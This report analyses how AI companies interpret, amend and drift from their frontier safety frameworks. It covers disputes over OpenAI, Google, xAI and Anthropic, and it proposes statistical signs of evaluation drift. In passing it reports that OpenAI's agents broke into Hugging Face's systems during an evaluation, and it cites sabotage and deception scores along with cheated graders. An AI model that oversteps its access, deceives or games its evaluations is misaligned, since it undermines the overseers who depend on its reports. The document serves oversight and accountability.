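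Testers can check a grader by giving it a known correct answer, a known wrong answer, and an answer obtained by cheating. The third would have exposed the missing condition in OpenAI's version of ExploitGym. Testers can also keep a copy of the logs where the model cannot alter it. If a model helped write the test software, someone who understands the code can rerun these checks after every change.

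OpenAI has focused on how it responds to warnings. It now requires reasoning monitors on all evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company is also writing clearer rules about who can stop a run and approve restarting it, which might have helped in early July.

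These checks take time. Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models while it introduced the checks, and OpenAI accepted stricter controls "at the cost of research velocity". Trying to open a website from a test machine takes seconds, but if the page loads, repairing and rechecking the environment could use up much of a 48-hour evaluation. A team close to a launch would then have to delay its results, drop the test or run it in an environment it knows is faulty.

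## Narrow readings and late amendments of the rules

Even a sound test has no effect unless the company acts on the result. If a model crosses a threshold, the framework may require new safeguards, a published analysis or a delay, any of which could take longer than the launch schedule allows. A company that doesn't want to comply can break the rule, but it can also avoid a formal violation by deciding that the rule doesn't cover the launch or by changing the text.

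Companies can read their safety rules narrowly because they interpret those rules themselves. Under the policy Anthropic used until February 2026, its chief executive or Responsible Scaling Officer decided how to resolve any unintended ambiguity, and the company aimed to clarify the wording in the next update. People often notice an ambiguity only when a model first triggers the rule, which tends to happen just before a launch.

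In five disputes, critics have accused four companies of reading their safety rules too narrowly or amending them late. Several of the accusations come from the Midas Project, a campaigning watchdog that looks for violations of AI companies' safety policies, so they need checking against the documents. No regulator is known to have ruled on any of the five.

### OpenAI and the missing condition

OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, called it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists several requirements for a model at that level, including safeguards against misalignment before large-scale use inside the company. These safeguards are meant to catch a model that deceives its developers or works against them.

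OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex* system card describes the safeguards OpenAI used. OpenAI had trained the model to refuse harmful requests, monitored conversations and restricted some accounts to limit misuse by customers. To guard against misalignment, it used software to review its own staff's use of the model, but only after the fact. OpenAI admitted that this monitoring was not good enough for a Safeguards Report, the document in which it argues that its protections are sufficient. It also wrote that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require misalignment safeguards only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

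The Midas Project argued that the High rating alone should have triggered the safeguards. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which presents the watchdog's findings, reports that two other critics, Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded that the wording was unambiguous. OpenAI disputed that its framework required the safeguards in this case.

The critics' reading of the framework is the more natural one, though OpenAI's is not absurd. The framework mentions long-range autonomy in the column that describes the risk, not in the column that lists the safeguards. OpenAI wrote other conditions, such as "for external deployment", into the safeguards column, so a reader would expect to find this one there too. OpenAI's reading has some support in a separate table, which calls for a misalignment safeguards report when a model has both long-range autonomy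 and a High rating in any category. For cybersecurity, that entry would add little if a High rating were enough by itself. The wording was also unclear to at least one reader before the disputed launch. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 text, listed misalignment safeguards as a consequence of High cyber capability, but added "probably".

Even under its own reading, OpenAI needed to know whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. It acknowledged having no robust test for this and relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks. Other evidence in the system card is mixed. US government testers saw the model still making progress on hard cyber tasks after tens of hours, but it solved nothing in Irregular's test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks. Apollo Research found little deception, but scored the model's ability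 to sabotage AI research when told to at 0.88 out of 1, up from 0.75 for GPT-5.2.

OpenAI had no evidence that the model was inclined to misbehave or had the autonomy to succeed, but that means little without a good test. By contrast, Anthropic's policy at the time required the company to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was below it.

OpenAI and its critics agree on the facts and dispute only whether there was a breach. Nothing shows that OpenAI adopted its reading of the rule because of the launch date, although it first published that reading alongside the first model the rule affected. Experts raised the question again after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…* (2026). OpenAI monitors all use of its later Astra model as an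 agent, including in training and evaluation, and the monitors can prompt its security staff to interrupt dangerous activity. This monitoring is much closer to what the critics thought the framework required in February.

### Models that fell outside the rule

Gallagher describes how Google and xAI, the maker of the Grok models, each argued that a rule or a new round of tests did not apply to the kind of model they were releasing.

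On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini model reasons for longer before answering. The update scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of symbolic reasoning, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. In its safety framework, as Gallagher quotes it, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published any. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later added that Google had carried out additional safety evaluations, and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. The Midas Project suspects that the updated Deep Think was already running on this newer model.

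Google's first answer does not settle whether it complied, because the rule as quoted depends on how well the update performs, not on which model it is built on. A model can score much higher just by reasoning for longer, and puzzles are a poor measure of danger, but the extra reasoning could also help someone plan a cyberattack. Google's later answer might settle the question. In the quoted passage, Google promises to run evaluations but not to publish them, so it complied if its additional tests covered the risks in its framework. It did not say which tests it ran. The claim about the newer model is an inference from the timing of the two releases.

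xAI's rule was much more precise. In August 2025 it published a framework under which it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50 per cent of the time on MASK, a benchmark for honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9 per cent. xAI replied that the limit did not apply because the model was designed for coding.

This has some merit, since people rarely ask a coding model for the kind of statement that an honesty test examines. But a coding agent also reports on its own work, and a false report that the tests passed can do real damage. Gallagher argues that the risk of losing control is greater with agents than with chatbots. xAI could also have written an exception for coding models into the framework it had published a week earlier. This is the hardest of the five cases to defend as a reading of the text, because nobody disputes the limit or the score.

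xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49 per cent, just inside the limit. A score that close to the line says little about which side the model is really on. If a test has 1,000 independent questions and the true rate is near 50 per cent, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000), or about 1.6 percentage points. A model that really lied 50.5 per cent of the time could easily score 49. A limit like this needs a margin for error, or a rule for how many times the company may run the test.

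### When Anthropic owed an analysis of Mythos Preview

Anthropic began using Claude Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026, the day version 3.0 of its RSP took effect. On 7 April it announced the model and published an analysis of the model's risks. The blog post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that the analysis was probably late.

Two rules in version 3.0 could have set an earlier date. When Anthropic publicly deployed a model significantly more capable than those in its latest Risk Report, it had to publish a discussion of how the model changed the report's analysis. It also had to publish such a discussion within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose "significant risks above and beyond those posed by our public models".

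The case is stronger under the rule on public deployment. In April, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to large companies such as Apple and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations, so they could look for flaws in important software. The general public had no access, but Anthropic's system card still classed this as a release that triggered the rule. Many of the large companies had already been using the model for several weeks. If access for selected organisations counted as public deployment in April, it is hard to see why it did not count in March. The post's author considers this a violation on most plausible readings of the rule.

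The post quotes no reply from Anthropic, but the company could answer that the earlier access was a limited research trial. This defence has some merit. Outside testing is itself a safety measure, and requiring a company to publish a risk analysis before any outsider uses a model would delay it. Version 3.0 lacked a clear definition of "publicly deploy", which would have settled the question.

It is even less certain whether Anthropic broke the 30-day rule. It published its analysis 42 days after internal use of Mythos Preview began, but the 30 days started only when it determined that the model posed significant extra risk. The analysis was late only if Anthropic had determined this before about 8 March, and the rule set no deadline for deciding. Anthropic rated the risk from misaligned behaviour as "very low, but higher than for previous models". A very low risk does not qualify if "significant"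 refers to the size of the risk, but Mythos Preview might qualify if it refers to the increase over earlier models. The author found this unclear, and thought the dispute mattered mainly as a sign of whether Anthropic could follow its own checklist.

Anthropic rewrote the rule in May and described the change only as a refinement. It must now publish an analysis if an internal model's risks "significantly exceed" those of every model it has already analysed publicly, which makes clear that the test is the increase in risk. The internal rule now covers only misalignment and automated research. Anthropic still has no deadline for deciding whether a model meets the test, and the policy still does not define public deployment.

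### Missing risk tiers and a second rulebook

The remaining dispute concerns OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which the company published in May 2026 partly to comply with California's SB 53. That law requires a large developer to follow the framework it publishes. Nolan and Forlini (2026) report in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the company promised to assign each new model to one of three risk tiers in each of four categories: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Each tier has its own safeguards.

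The system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September contain no tiers. The Midas Project alleges that OpenAI has broken the law at least three times this year. OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance and that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

OpenAI's reply is more convincing for cybersecurity than for loss of control. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "critical" for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework, so readers learned how dangerous it thought the model was, even without a tier. But the watchdog points out that the framework includes no assessment of loss of control. The 2025 text largely supports this, since it lists related abilities, such as undermining safeguards, only as research categories, which OpenAI studies without promising to measure them at every launch. OpenAI has not said that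 it assigned the tiers internally, but it may have done so and left them out of the system cards. In that case, the question is whether the cards adequately summarized its assessments.

Four of the five disputes, all except Google's, involve a rule about models that deceive people or escape control. Companies have less practice measuring these risks than testing for weapons or hacking skills. When a company has no established test, a narrow reading of the rule also means it doesn't have to produce a result.

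Anthropic also has two sets of rules, but the more detailed one, the RSP, is voluntary. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. Gallagher describes the framework as much thinner than the RSP, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them, and argues that an auditor would probably find Anthropic compliant because the framework is easy to comply with. If Anthropic did publish the Mythos analysis late, it may have broken only the voluntary policy.

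Anthropic says it wants to keep the RSP focused on the catastrophic risks it considers most important and to address differing legal requirements elsewhere. That is reasonable, since the laws define catastrophic risk differently from the RSP and from one another. Separate documents may also encourage a company to make more ambitious promises, because its lawyers would advise it to make fewer if every detailed promise could lead to a fine. But the public mostly judges Anthropic by the RSP, and few people have read the document covering the legal requirements, which is the one the state can most easily enforce.

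The legal document can also be the more demanding one, as it is at OpenAI, at least on loss of control. A company with two frameworks can answer a complaint about one by pointing to the other, as OpenAI did in September. Having two documents is easier to defend if the company states, for each launch, which rules apply and where it has reported the result.

### Amendments to Anthropic's policy

A company that finds a rule unsuitable can amend it openly, which is more honest than stretching the wording. Anthropic has the best public record of doing this. It has amended its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) seven times since the start of 2025. It publishes each version, usually with a marked-up comparison, and logs the changes on its website.

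| Version and date | Main changes | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1, 31 March 2025 | Adds a threshold for helping state weapons programmes; drops the promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Mixed |
| 2.2, 14 May 2025 | Excludes more insiders from the ASL-3 security standard | Looser |
| 3.0, 24 February 2026 | Drops the commitment to pause; adds Risk Reports and a public list of safety goals | Looser on action, stricter on disclosure |
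| 3.1, 2 April 2026 | Clarifies the threshold for automated research; confirms that Anthropic may still choose to pause | Mostly clarification |
| 3.2, 29 April 2026 | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | Stricter |
| 3.3, 26 May 2026 | Redefines the threshold for novel weapons; rewrites the rule at issue in the Mythos dispute | Mixed |
| 3.4, 8 July 2026 | Narrows the automated-research threshold; fewer staff must receive full Risk Reports; public versions must disclose redactions | Mixed |

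A published change can still go unnoticed. In 2023, Anthropic promised to define ASL-4, including the tests that would warn of it, by the time it reached ASL-3. It reached ASL-3 with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 without having defined the warning tests. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* asked what had happened to the promise. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and denied that Anthropic could change its commitments at any time, saying it had a defined process for updates. Anthropic had recorded its decision to drop the promise in the policy's change log in March, explaining that the promise would add unnecessary complexity. But the summary on its website mentioned only the replacement, a commitment to reconsider the thresholds whenever the company upgraded its safeguards.

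A technical clarification in the July 2026 version made one threshold harder to cross. Anthropic considers the threshold for automated research crossed if AI doubles the pace of progress. Suppose progress would have slowed to half its usual pace without AI tools, but AI keeps it constant. AI has then doubled the pace compared with what would otherwise have happened, but progress hasn't accelerated. Anthropic decided that this would not count, because the threshold is meant to detect a runaway feedback loop. The argument is sensible, and the change probably made no difference to the August Risk Report, in which Anthropic put the speed-up at less than a doubling.

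Anthropic also changed the rules on timing in July. A Risk Report may now describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication, so that staff don't have to rush to analyse very recent changes. Anthropic gave a similar reason in 2024 for testing less often. The extra time is likely to make reports better, but a model that the company starts using during those 30 days may not be covered until the next report, unless it triggers a separate analysis.

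### The security change before Claude Opus 4

The amendment of 14 May 2025 changed one footnote, eight days before Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 as its first model with ASL-3 protections. The ASL-3 security standard is meant to stop people from stealing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anthropic had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state from the standard. The amendment also excluded every "sophisticated" insider, which Anthropic defined as anyone who had continuous access to the systems that process the weights or could request temporary access.

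Anthropic called this a minor revision. It argued that a novice seeking help with a biological weapon was more likely to use a jailbreak, a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards, than a stolen model, and that few employees could steal one. For automated research, Anthropic was mainly worried about a model sabotaging the company from within, which does not require theft.

How far the change lowered the standard depends on how many employees could request access, and Anthropic gave no number. If many could, the exclusion matters even if all of them are honest, because a criminal group can steal an employee's account and use its access. The standard was still supposed to keep such groups out. The argument about novices is sound but incomplete, because rivals and governments would have good reason to steal a model that can do a researcher's job.

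The timing also raises the question of whether Anthropic's security would have met the old standard. It may have, or the company could have complied through temporary measures, which the policy allowed if they gave the same level of protection. Anthropic has not published an assessment of its security against the earlier wording, so any claim of a breach would be an inference from the dates.

### Version 3.0 and the commitment to pause

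Under its earlier policy, Anthropic committed not to train or deploy a model capable of causing a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable, which in practice meant pausing if the safeguards weren't ready. Version 3.0 of the policy removed that commitment. The strongest safeguards, such as security good enough to stop a government from stealing a model, became recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic will still delay in certain cases, for example if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor is close behind.

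Anthropic gave three reasons. First, it had often been unable to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, and by the time slow studies such as laboratory trials were finished, stronger models were available. Second, political support for regulation had weakened. Third, one company could not meet some of the higher requirements alone. The research organisation RAND had judged its highest level of security "currently not possible". Anthropic added that defining the higher levels of safeguards weakly would have made the rules easy to satisfy but undermined their purpose.

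Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy and led the work on version 3.0, gave another reason. According to Gallagher, he wrote that the earlier policy had put the company under "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". A model that crossed certain thresholds could have forced Anthropic to slow down while competitors carried on. He also said he did not believe Anthropic had made unreasonable calls under this pressure.

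Karnofsky's description of the pressure is valuable because companies seldom admit to it, but it also helped to justify the change he was proposing, so he had a reason to emphasise it. His view that the calls were reasonable is an insider's judgement of his own company. The best-documented call, on Claude Opus 4.6, rested partly on a staff survey with a one-sided follow-up, though METR agreed that the risk was very low. This fits Karnofsky's account fairly well, since a conclusion can be reasonable even if the procedure favoured it.

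If crossing a threshold no longer halts the company, staff are under less pressure when they evaluate a model and can more easily admit that it has crossed the threshold. But the threshold was meant to halt the company, and a more honest report protects people only if somebody acts on it.

Williams and Freund weigh this trade in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI. They disliked the new version at first, mainly because dropping the pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They became more positive on closer reading. They already thought a real pause unlikely, and the old policy had an escape clause under which Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones. Anthropic also kept all its existing protections. They concluded that it is better for the company to admit a constraint than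 to retain a promise it would not honour in practice.

They are still concerned that Anthropic had let people believe the commitment was firmer than it was, and that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own rules without adding any transparency. They also expect a company that admits to a high risk in a Risk Report to attract less attention than one that stops work.

### Telling learning from drift

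Each amendment is a deliberate act and so isn't drift by itself, but a series of them can be if each takes the previous one as its starting point, as NASA's repeated waivers did. Four questions help distinguish this kind of drift from amendments that reflect what a company has learned.

Three questions help in judging a late amendment to a rule. The first is whether the company made the change before it knew the test result, because a rule does not constrain anything if the company loosens it after a model fails. The second is whether the company explained the change with evidence about the risk or the tests, and not only about its competitors or schedule. The third is who approved the change, and whether any of the approvers were independent of the launch.

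It also matters whether the company ever tightens a rule. Honest mistakes in a first draft should leave some rules too strict and others too loose. If each of seven amendments were equally likely to loosen or tighten the rules, the chance that all seven would loosen them is 1 in 128. Loosening is probably more likely than tightening, since a company may deliberately write a cautious first draft, but a long run of loosening would still be suspicious. Anthropic's amendments do not show such a run.

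The May 2025 change does badly on these questions. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the company had started preparing ASL-3 protections before Claude Opus 4, and its *Activating ASL-3 protections* says it decided in the lead-up to the launch to apply them. By 14 May, Anthropic therefore probably knew which standard the model would have to meet and how good its own security was. It supported the change with an argument about likely attackers but published no data. The amendment tightened no requirements, and it looks more like an adjustment to fit a launch than a lesson from experience, even if it added little risk.

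Version 3.0 does better, though not on every question. Anthropic wrote that it wanted to restructure the policy before reaching the higher levels, and it had not declared that any model had reached them. But it could foresee the result, since it had just called Opus 4.6 a "gray zone" case, expected models to cross the research threshold soon, and began using the much stronger Mythos Preview on the day the new version took effect. It gave detailed evidence that the thresholds were hard to measure, which is a lesson about testing. Its argument about competitors is a different kind of reason, because it would justify loosening even a rule that worked perfectly. The new version did tighten the rules on disclosure, and Anthropic strengthened outside review two months later.

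The approval process was the same for both. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose amendments and also decide whether to launch. The board must approve amendments, but the Long-Term Benefit Trust cannot veto them. Version 3.0 added one stronger check on launches, which requires both the board and the Trust to approve the Risk Report if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that competitors would create the risk anyway.

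## Signs that evaluation practice has diverged from the documents

Anyone can find amendments to a company's framework by comparing the new text with the old one, but drift leaves the text unchanged. People looking for drift need other evidence, such as publication dates, missing results and records of who tested what and when. Outsiders can look for the first five signs in the table, while the last five require access to the company's records or staff. None of the ten proves a departure, because each can also have an innocent cause.

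| Sign | What to measure | Who can see it | Innocent cause | What would confirm a departure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report published after release | Days from first customer access to publication | Anyone | Staff finished the tests in time but not the write-up | Internal results dated after the release decision |
| Test missing from the new system card | Tests in the last card with neither a result nor an explanation in the new one | Anyone | The test became too easy, or a harder one replaced it | A test plan that includes the test, and no run in the logs |
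| Results from a different snapshot | Share of results that come from the released version | Anyone, if the company names the version tested | The two versions are nearly identical | A clearly higher score when testers repeat the same test on the released version |
| Missing elicitation details | Details given for the last model but not for this one | Anyone | The details would help attackers or competitors | Logs with fewer attempts or weaker tools than the procedure requires |
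| Amendment close to a launch | Days between the two, and whether staff already had the test result | Anyone for the dates; insiders for the result | Launches are frequent, or the company had long planned the change | Drafts written in response to the result |
| Shortened testing | Actual test days divided by planned days, for each kind of test | Evaluation staff and their managers | Automation made the work faster | Planned work that nobody did |
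| Frequent or long-lasting waivers | Waivers per launch, and days each stays open | The officer who signs them, and reviewers | The rule is obsolete and an amendment is under way | The same waiver renewed at launch after launch |
| Steps signed off in batches | Share of steps signed within the same hour | Anyone with access to the sign-off records | Staff did the work on time and the paperwork later | A signature dated before the test finished |
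| Re-runs only after unwelcome results | Re-run rates after worrying and reassuring results | Evaluation staff with the full logs | A fault that affects only high scores, such as cheating | No recorded fault, and only the reassuring run reported |
| Staff unsure which procedure applies | Share of staff who can name the version in force | Whoever surveys them | The company amended it last week | Test plans that follow a superseded version |

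Outsiders can sometimes repeat a test on the released model. They need internal records to confirm most of the other signs, so their evidence usually stays at the inferred grade.

### Reading the outside signs

Outsiders can easily see that a report is late, but it is harder to tell whether the testing was late too. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) give the example of o3, the model behind OpenAI's Deep Research tool, in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*. OpenAI had rated the model's risk as "medium" and promised a system card, but had not yet published it. The rating suggests that OpenAI had already done some testing, so perhaps only the write-up was late. However, outsiders had no way to check the rating until the card appeared.

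A missing test is less suspicious if the company has already given a reason to drop it. In its GPT-5 system card, OpenAI wrote that its standard test of requests for forbidden content had become relatively saturated and no longer gave a useful signal of small changes, but it still published the results. If that test disappeared from a later card, readers would know the likely reason. They would have more reason for concern if a test whose last score was far from the maximum disappeared without explanation and no harder test replaced it.

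Software that tracks such changes can also report false ones. ConductAtlas' *Change record · Artifact of a Superseded Extractor* (2026) withdraws a change that the monitoring service had recorded in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 system card on 4 September. The old version of its software had counted differences in things like page titles and navigation links as part of the document, and an improved version showed that the two copies contained the same text. The false record stood for more than a month, and anyone relying on it could have wrongly accused OpenAI of quietly editing its card.

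It can be hard to tell whether a company tested the version it released. Mowshowitz argued in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* that OpenAI's card mostly reported tests of something other than o1. He thought the scores on many of the dangerous-capability tests were unreasonably poor even for a weaker, earlier snapshot, and he also blamed poor elicitation. He found the results of METR's evaluation, which he presumed had used the final model, much more worrying.

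A gap between a company's score and an outsider's is weak evidence, though, because such gaps are common. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 100,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 98.2 per cent of the model and benchmark pairs, only one party reported a result. Where several organisations reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than 5 per cent in about half the cases. Outsiders also usually test a model with its safeguards on, and refusals can lower its score, so an outsider's score is more informative when it is higher than the company's than when it is lower.

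Missing details about elicitation are even more common. Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5 per cent of results lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce them. If the same is true of results from companies that follow their procedures, finding a setting missing multiplies the odds that a company has drifted from its procedures by at most 1/0.965, or about 1.04. The 96.5 per cent figure covers benchmarks of all kinds, and safety tests may be better documented. It is stronger evidence of drift when a company stops reporting a detail it used to report.

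One company's shorter report may reflect an industry-wide decline in openness rather than a rushed launch. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, cites a fall in the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index from 58 to 40.

Frequent launches make the timing of amendments hard to interpret. Suppose a company launches a model every 45 days, and a critic counts an amendment as suspicious if it comes in the 14 days before a launch. About 31 per cent of amendments made on random dates would qualify. If the company made seven amendments, about two would count as suspicious by chance. The critic therefore needs evidence other than the dates, as in the dispute over Anthropic's security standard.

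### What scorecards and reporting standards can detect

Several organisations collect outside evidence systematically. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic scored highest with 2.66 out of 4.3, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. Seven outside experts did the grading, though not all of them graded every area.

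The index is good at detecting what companies have openly changed or failed to publish. It found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause, and that almost no company had obtained a genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations. It also found a timing problem that a system card could easily hide. OpenAI indicated that outside testing of a model "was only completed after some period of broad internal use".

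But the index depends on what companies disclose. The institute acknowledges that it cannot independently verify their claims, so it must assume that official reports are truthful. It also has trouble telling poor transparency from poor practice. It stopped collecting evidence on 3 June and ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment. About seven weeks later, OpenAI discovered that agents in one of its own evaluations had broken into Hugging Face. Two of the incidents in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests had happened by June, but Anthropic had not yet found them. A panel that grades published documents could hardly have detected faults that the companies had missed.

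A summary grade can also mislead about which tests took place. The index reports that no company ran human uplift trials on the flagship models it examined. Anthropic had published such trials for Claude Opus 4.6 in February, so this finding either concerns a later model or overlooks them. A reader would need the system cards to check whether Anthropic had dropped a test.

Other scorecards assess only the frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve of them against 65 criteria taken largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. The researchers found that some commitments had weakened without a clear justification, and that outsiders can't easily distinguish this from legitimate adaptation unless companies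 publish change logs with reasons. They also caution that documented commitments may not reflect what companies do. A company could improve its score by rewriting its framework without changing how it evaluates models.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a checklist for reports on chemical and biological benchmarks. The checklist includes the exact model version tested, how the company elicited the model's abilities and how many times it ran the test. It also includes how long staff had to interpret the results before deployment and any notable disagreements about them. Those last two items are the most useful for detecting launch pressure. If companies reported them consistently, outsiders could see whether the time for interpretation was shrinking.

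*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the checklist to spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. No report fully described elicitation or specified concretely what evidence would have changed the company's conclusion. Reed and colleagues thought that reports had become more detailed over time and cautioned that three reports might not represent the industry.

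In one case, the choice of test format hid an improvement. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59 per cent on a virology test in which the model picks a single answer. The test's developer, SecureBio, later used a harder format in which the model must identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44 per cent to o1's 35. SecureBio published its recommended method after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI had not departed from a method that was public at the time. This weakens the suspicion that OpenAI chose the easier format to make o3 look no more capable than o1.

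McCaslin and colleagues explain that STREAM assesses the quality of the reporting, not of the evaluation. A hurried team could therefore write a complete report on a weak test, and a thin report doesn't prove that the test was weak. The first version of STREAM also excludes red teaming and uplift trials, two of the slowest kinds of test.

### Records inside the company

Staff can detect a shortened test much more easily than outsiders can, provided somebody wrote down the plan before testing began. They can divide the time testing took by the time planned, so 10 days of testing against a plan of 20 gives a ratio of 0.5. Managers should calculate this ratio separately for each kind of test, because a combined ratio can hide a large cut. For example, automated tests might take 2 days instead of 10 because the company bought more computing power, while expert trials shrink from 10 days to 5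 because the launch is near. The combined ratio of 0.35 does not separate the faster automated tests, which may be harmless, from the cut to expert trials, which may not be.

How long a waiver stays open matters as much as how many waivers a lab grants. Four waivers that all close within a week are exceptions, but a lab that renews a single waiver at every launch has in effect changed the rule, as NASA did with its launch constraint on the shuttle's boosters. A fall in the number of waivers is not necessarily an improvement, because staff may have stopped asking for them.

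Sign-off times can reveal that people are completing a checklist without doing the checks. If a procedure has twelve steps spread over two weeks and one person signs all twelve within ten minutes on the last evening, that person probably didn't check each step when it happened. The work may still have been done properly. An auditor can compare the signatures with the computer logs of when each test started and finished.

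Selective re-runs can change a result even if staff conduct every run honestly. Suppose a model has an 80 per cent chance of scoring above the threshold for concern on any one run. If staff run the test once, they have a 20 per cent chance of clearing the model. If they allow up to three independent runs and stop at the first reassuring score, that chance rises to 1 − 0.8^3, or about 49 per cent. This is the same bias as in the follow-up to Anthropic's staff survey, but it is easier to detect because a complete log includes the abandoned runs. Some re-runs are justified, such as after a server crash, but staff should record the reason before they see the new score.

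Asking staff which version of the procedure applies takes only a few minutes. Some confusion is normal in a company that amends its rules as often as Anthropic does. The confusion matters most among the people who write test plans, because a plan that uses an outdated threshold can affect the launch decision.

### How often to expect a false alarm

Most of the inside signs are counts, and counts vary by chance. Suppose a lab averages three recorded departures per launch. If departures happen independently at a steady rate, the number at each launch follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of seven or more is

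P(X ≥ 7) = 1 − e^(−3) × (1 + 3 + 3^2/2! + … + 3^6/6!) ≈ 0.034

Seven departures would therefore occur by chance at about 3 per cent of launches, which seems rare enough to justify an investigation if the lab tracks only this indicator. If it tracks ten independent indicators of this kind, the chance of at least one false alarm at a given launch is 1 − (1 − 0.034)^10, or about 29 per cent. A lab with six launches a year would then have a false alarm at nearly two of them on average, even if nothing had changed.

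If the lab raised the alarm only at nine or more departures, the chance of a false alarm on at least one of the ten indicators would fall to about 4 per cent, but the lab would also miss more real changes. If the true average on one indicator doubled to six, an alarm set at seven would detect the change at 39 per cent of launches, and an alarm set at nine would detect it at only 15 per cent.

Combining launches works better. Over three launches, the lab would expect nine departures. An alarm at 16 would go off by chance only about 2 per cent of the time and would detect a doubling 71 per cent of the time. But the lab might release two more models before it noticed.

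Real departures don't follow this simple model exactly. One broken tool might cause four in a week, which makes a count of seven more common than the formula predicts. The indicators are not independent either. If training finishes late, the delay can shorten the tests, increase the number of waivers and lead staff to sign off steps in batches. Three alarms at one launch may therefore have a single cause, and should not count as three separate pieces of evidence.

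The lab also needs a fixed baseline. Suppose the count rises by one at each launch, from three to nine. Someone who compares each launch only with the previous one will never see a large jump and will come to accept nine as normal. Measured against the original average of three, the count would set off the alarm at seven.

### Why a low count is ambiguous

A low count of reported departures may mean that staff follow the procedure or that they are afraid to report them. Amy Edmondson ran into this problem when she compared drug errors in eight units at two hospitals for *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996). Units whose nurses described better leadership and working relationships had higher rates of detected errors, although she had expected better teams to make fewer mistakes.

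The researchers had learned of the errors partly from staff, so the rates depended on people's willingness to talk about them. An observer who didn't know the error rates visited the units and found large differences in openness. Nurses in some units discussed mistakes freely and tried to learn from them, while those in others expected blame and kept quiet. The more open units tended to have more detected errors. Edmondson proposed that the better teams were probably reporting more mistakes, not making more. However, the sample was only eight units and nobody knew the true number of errors, so some of the open units may also have made more.

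The number of departures from written procedure that an AI lab records depends on both how many occur and what share of them staff report. If a launch involves 12 departures and staff report a quarter of them, the lab will record three, the same number it would record if only three occurred and staff reported them all. If managers then encourage reporting and the share rises to half, while the true number falls from 12 to 8, the recorded count will rise from three to four even though the lab is following its procedures more closely.

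Managers should therefore be curious about unusually low counts of recorded departures too. A lab that averages three per launch will record none at about 5 per cent of launches by chance, which makes zero almost as surprising as seven. It may also help to look at what staff report. Those who report many small problems probably feel able to speak up, while those who report only serious problems, and nearly always anonymously, may not.

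### Whether staff feel able to report

Anthropic has a formal channel for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports people in AI companies who want to raise concerns, describes the version published in December 2025 in *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). Reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to Anthropic's president if they concerned the officer's own conduct. This was awkward because the officer also helps decide whether to launch a model, so a complaint about a rushed evaluation could easily be a complaint about the officer's decision.

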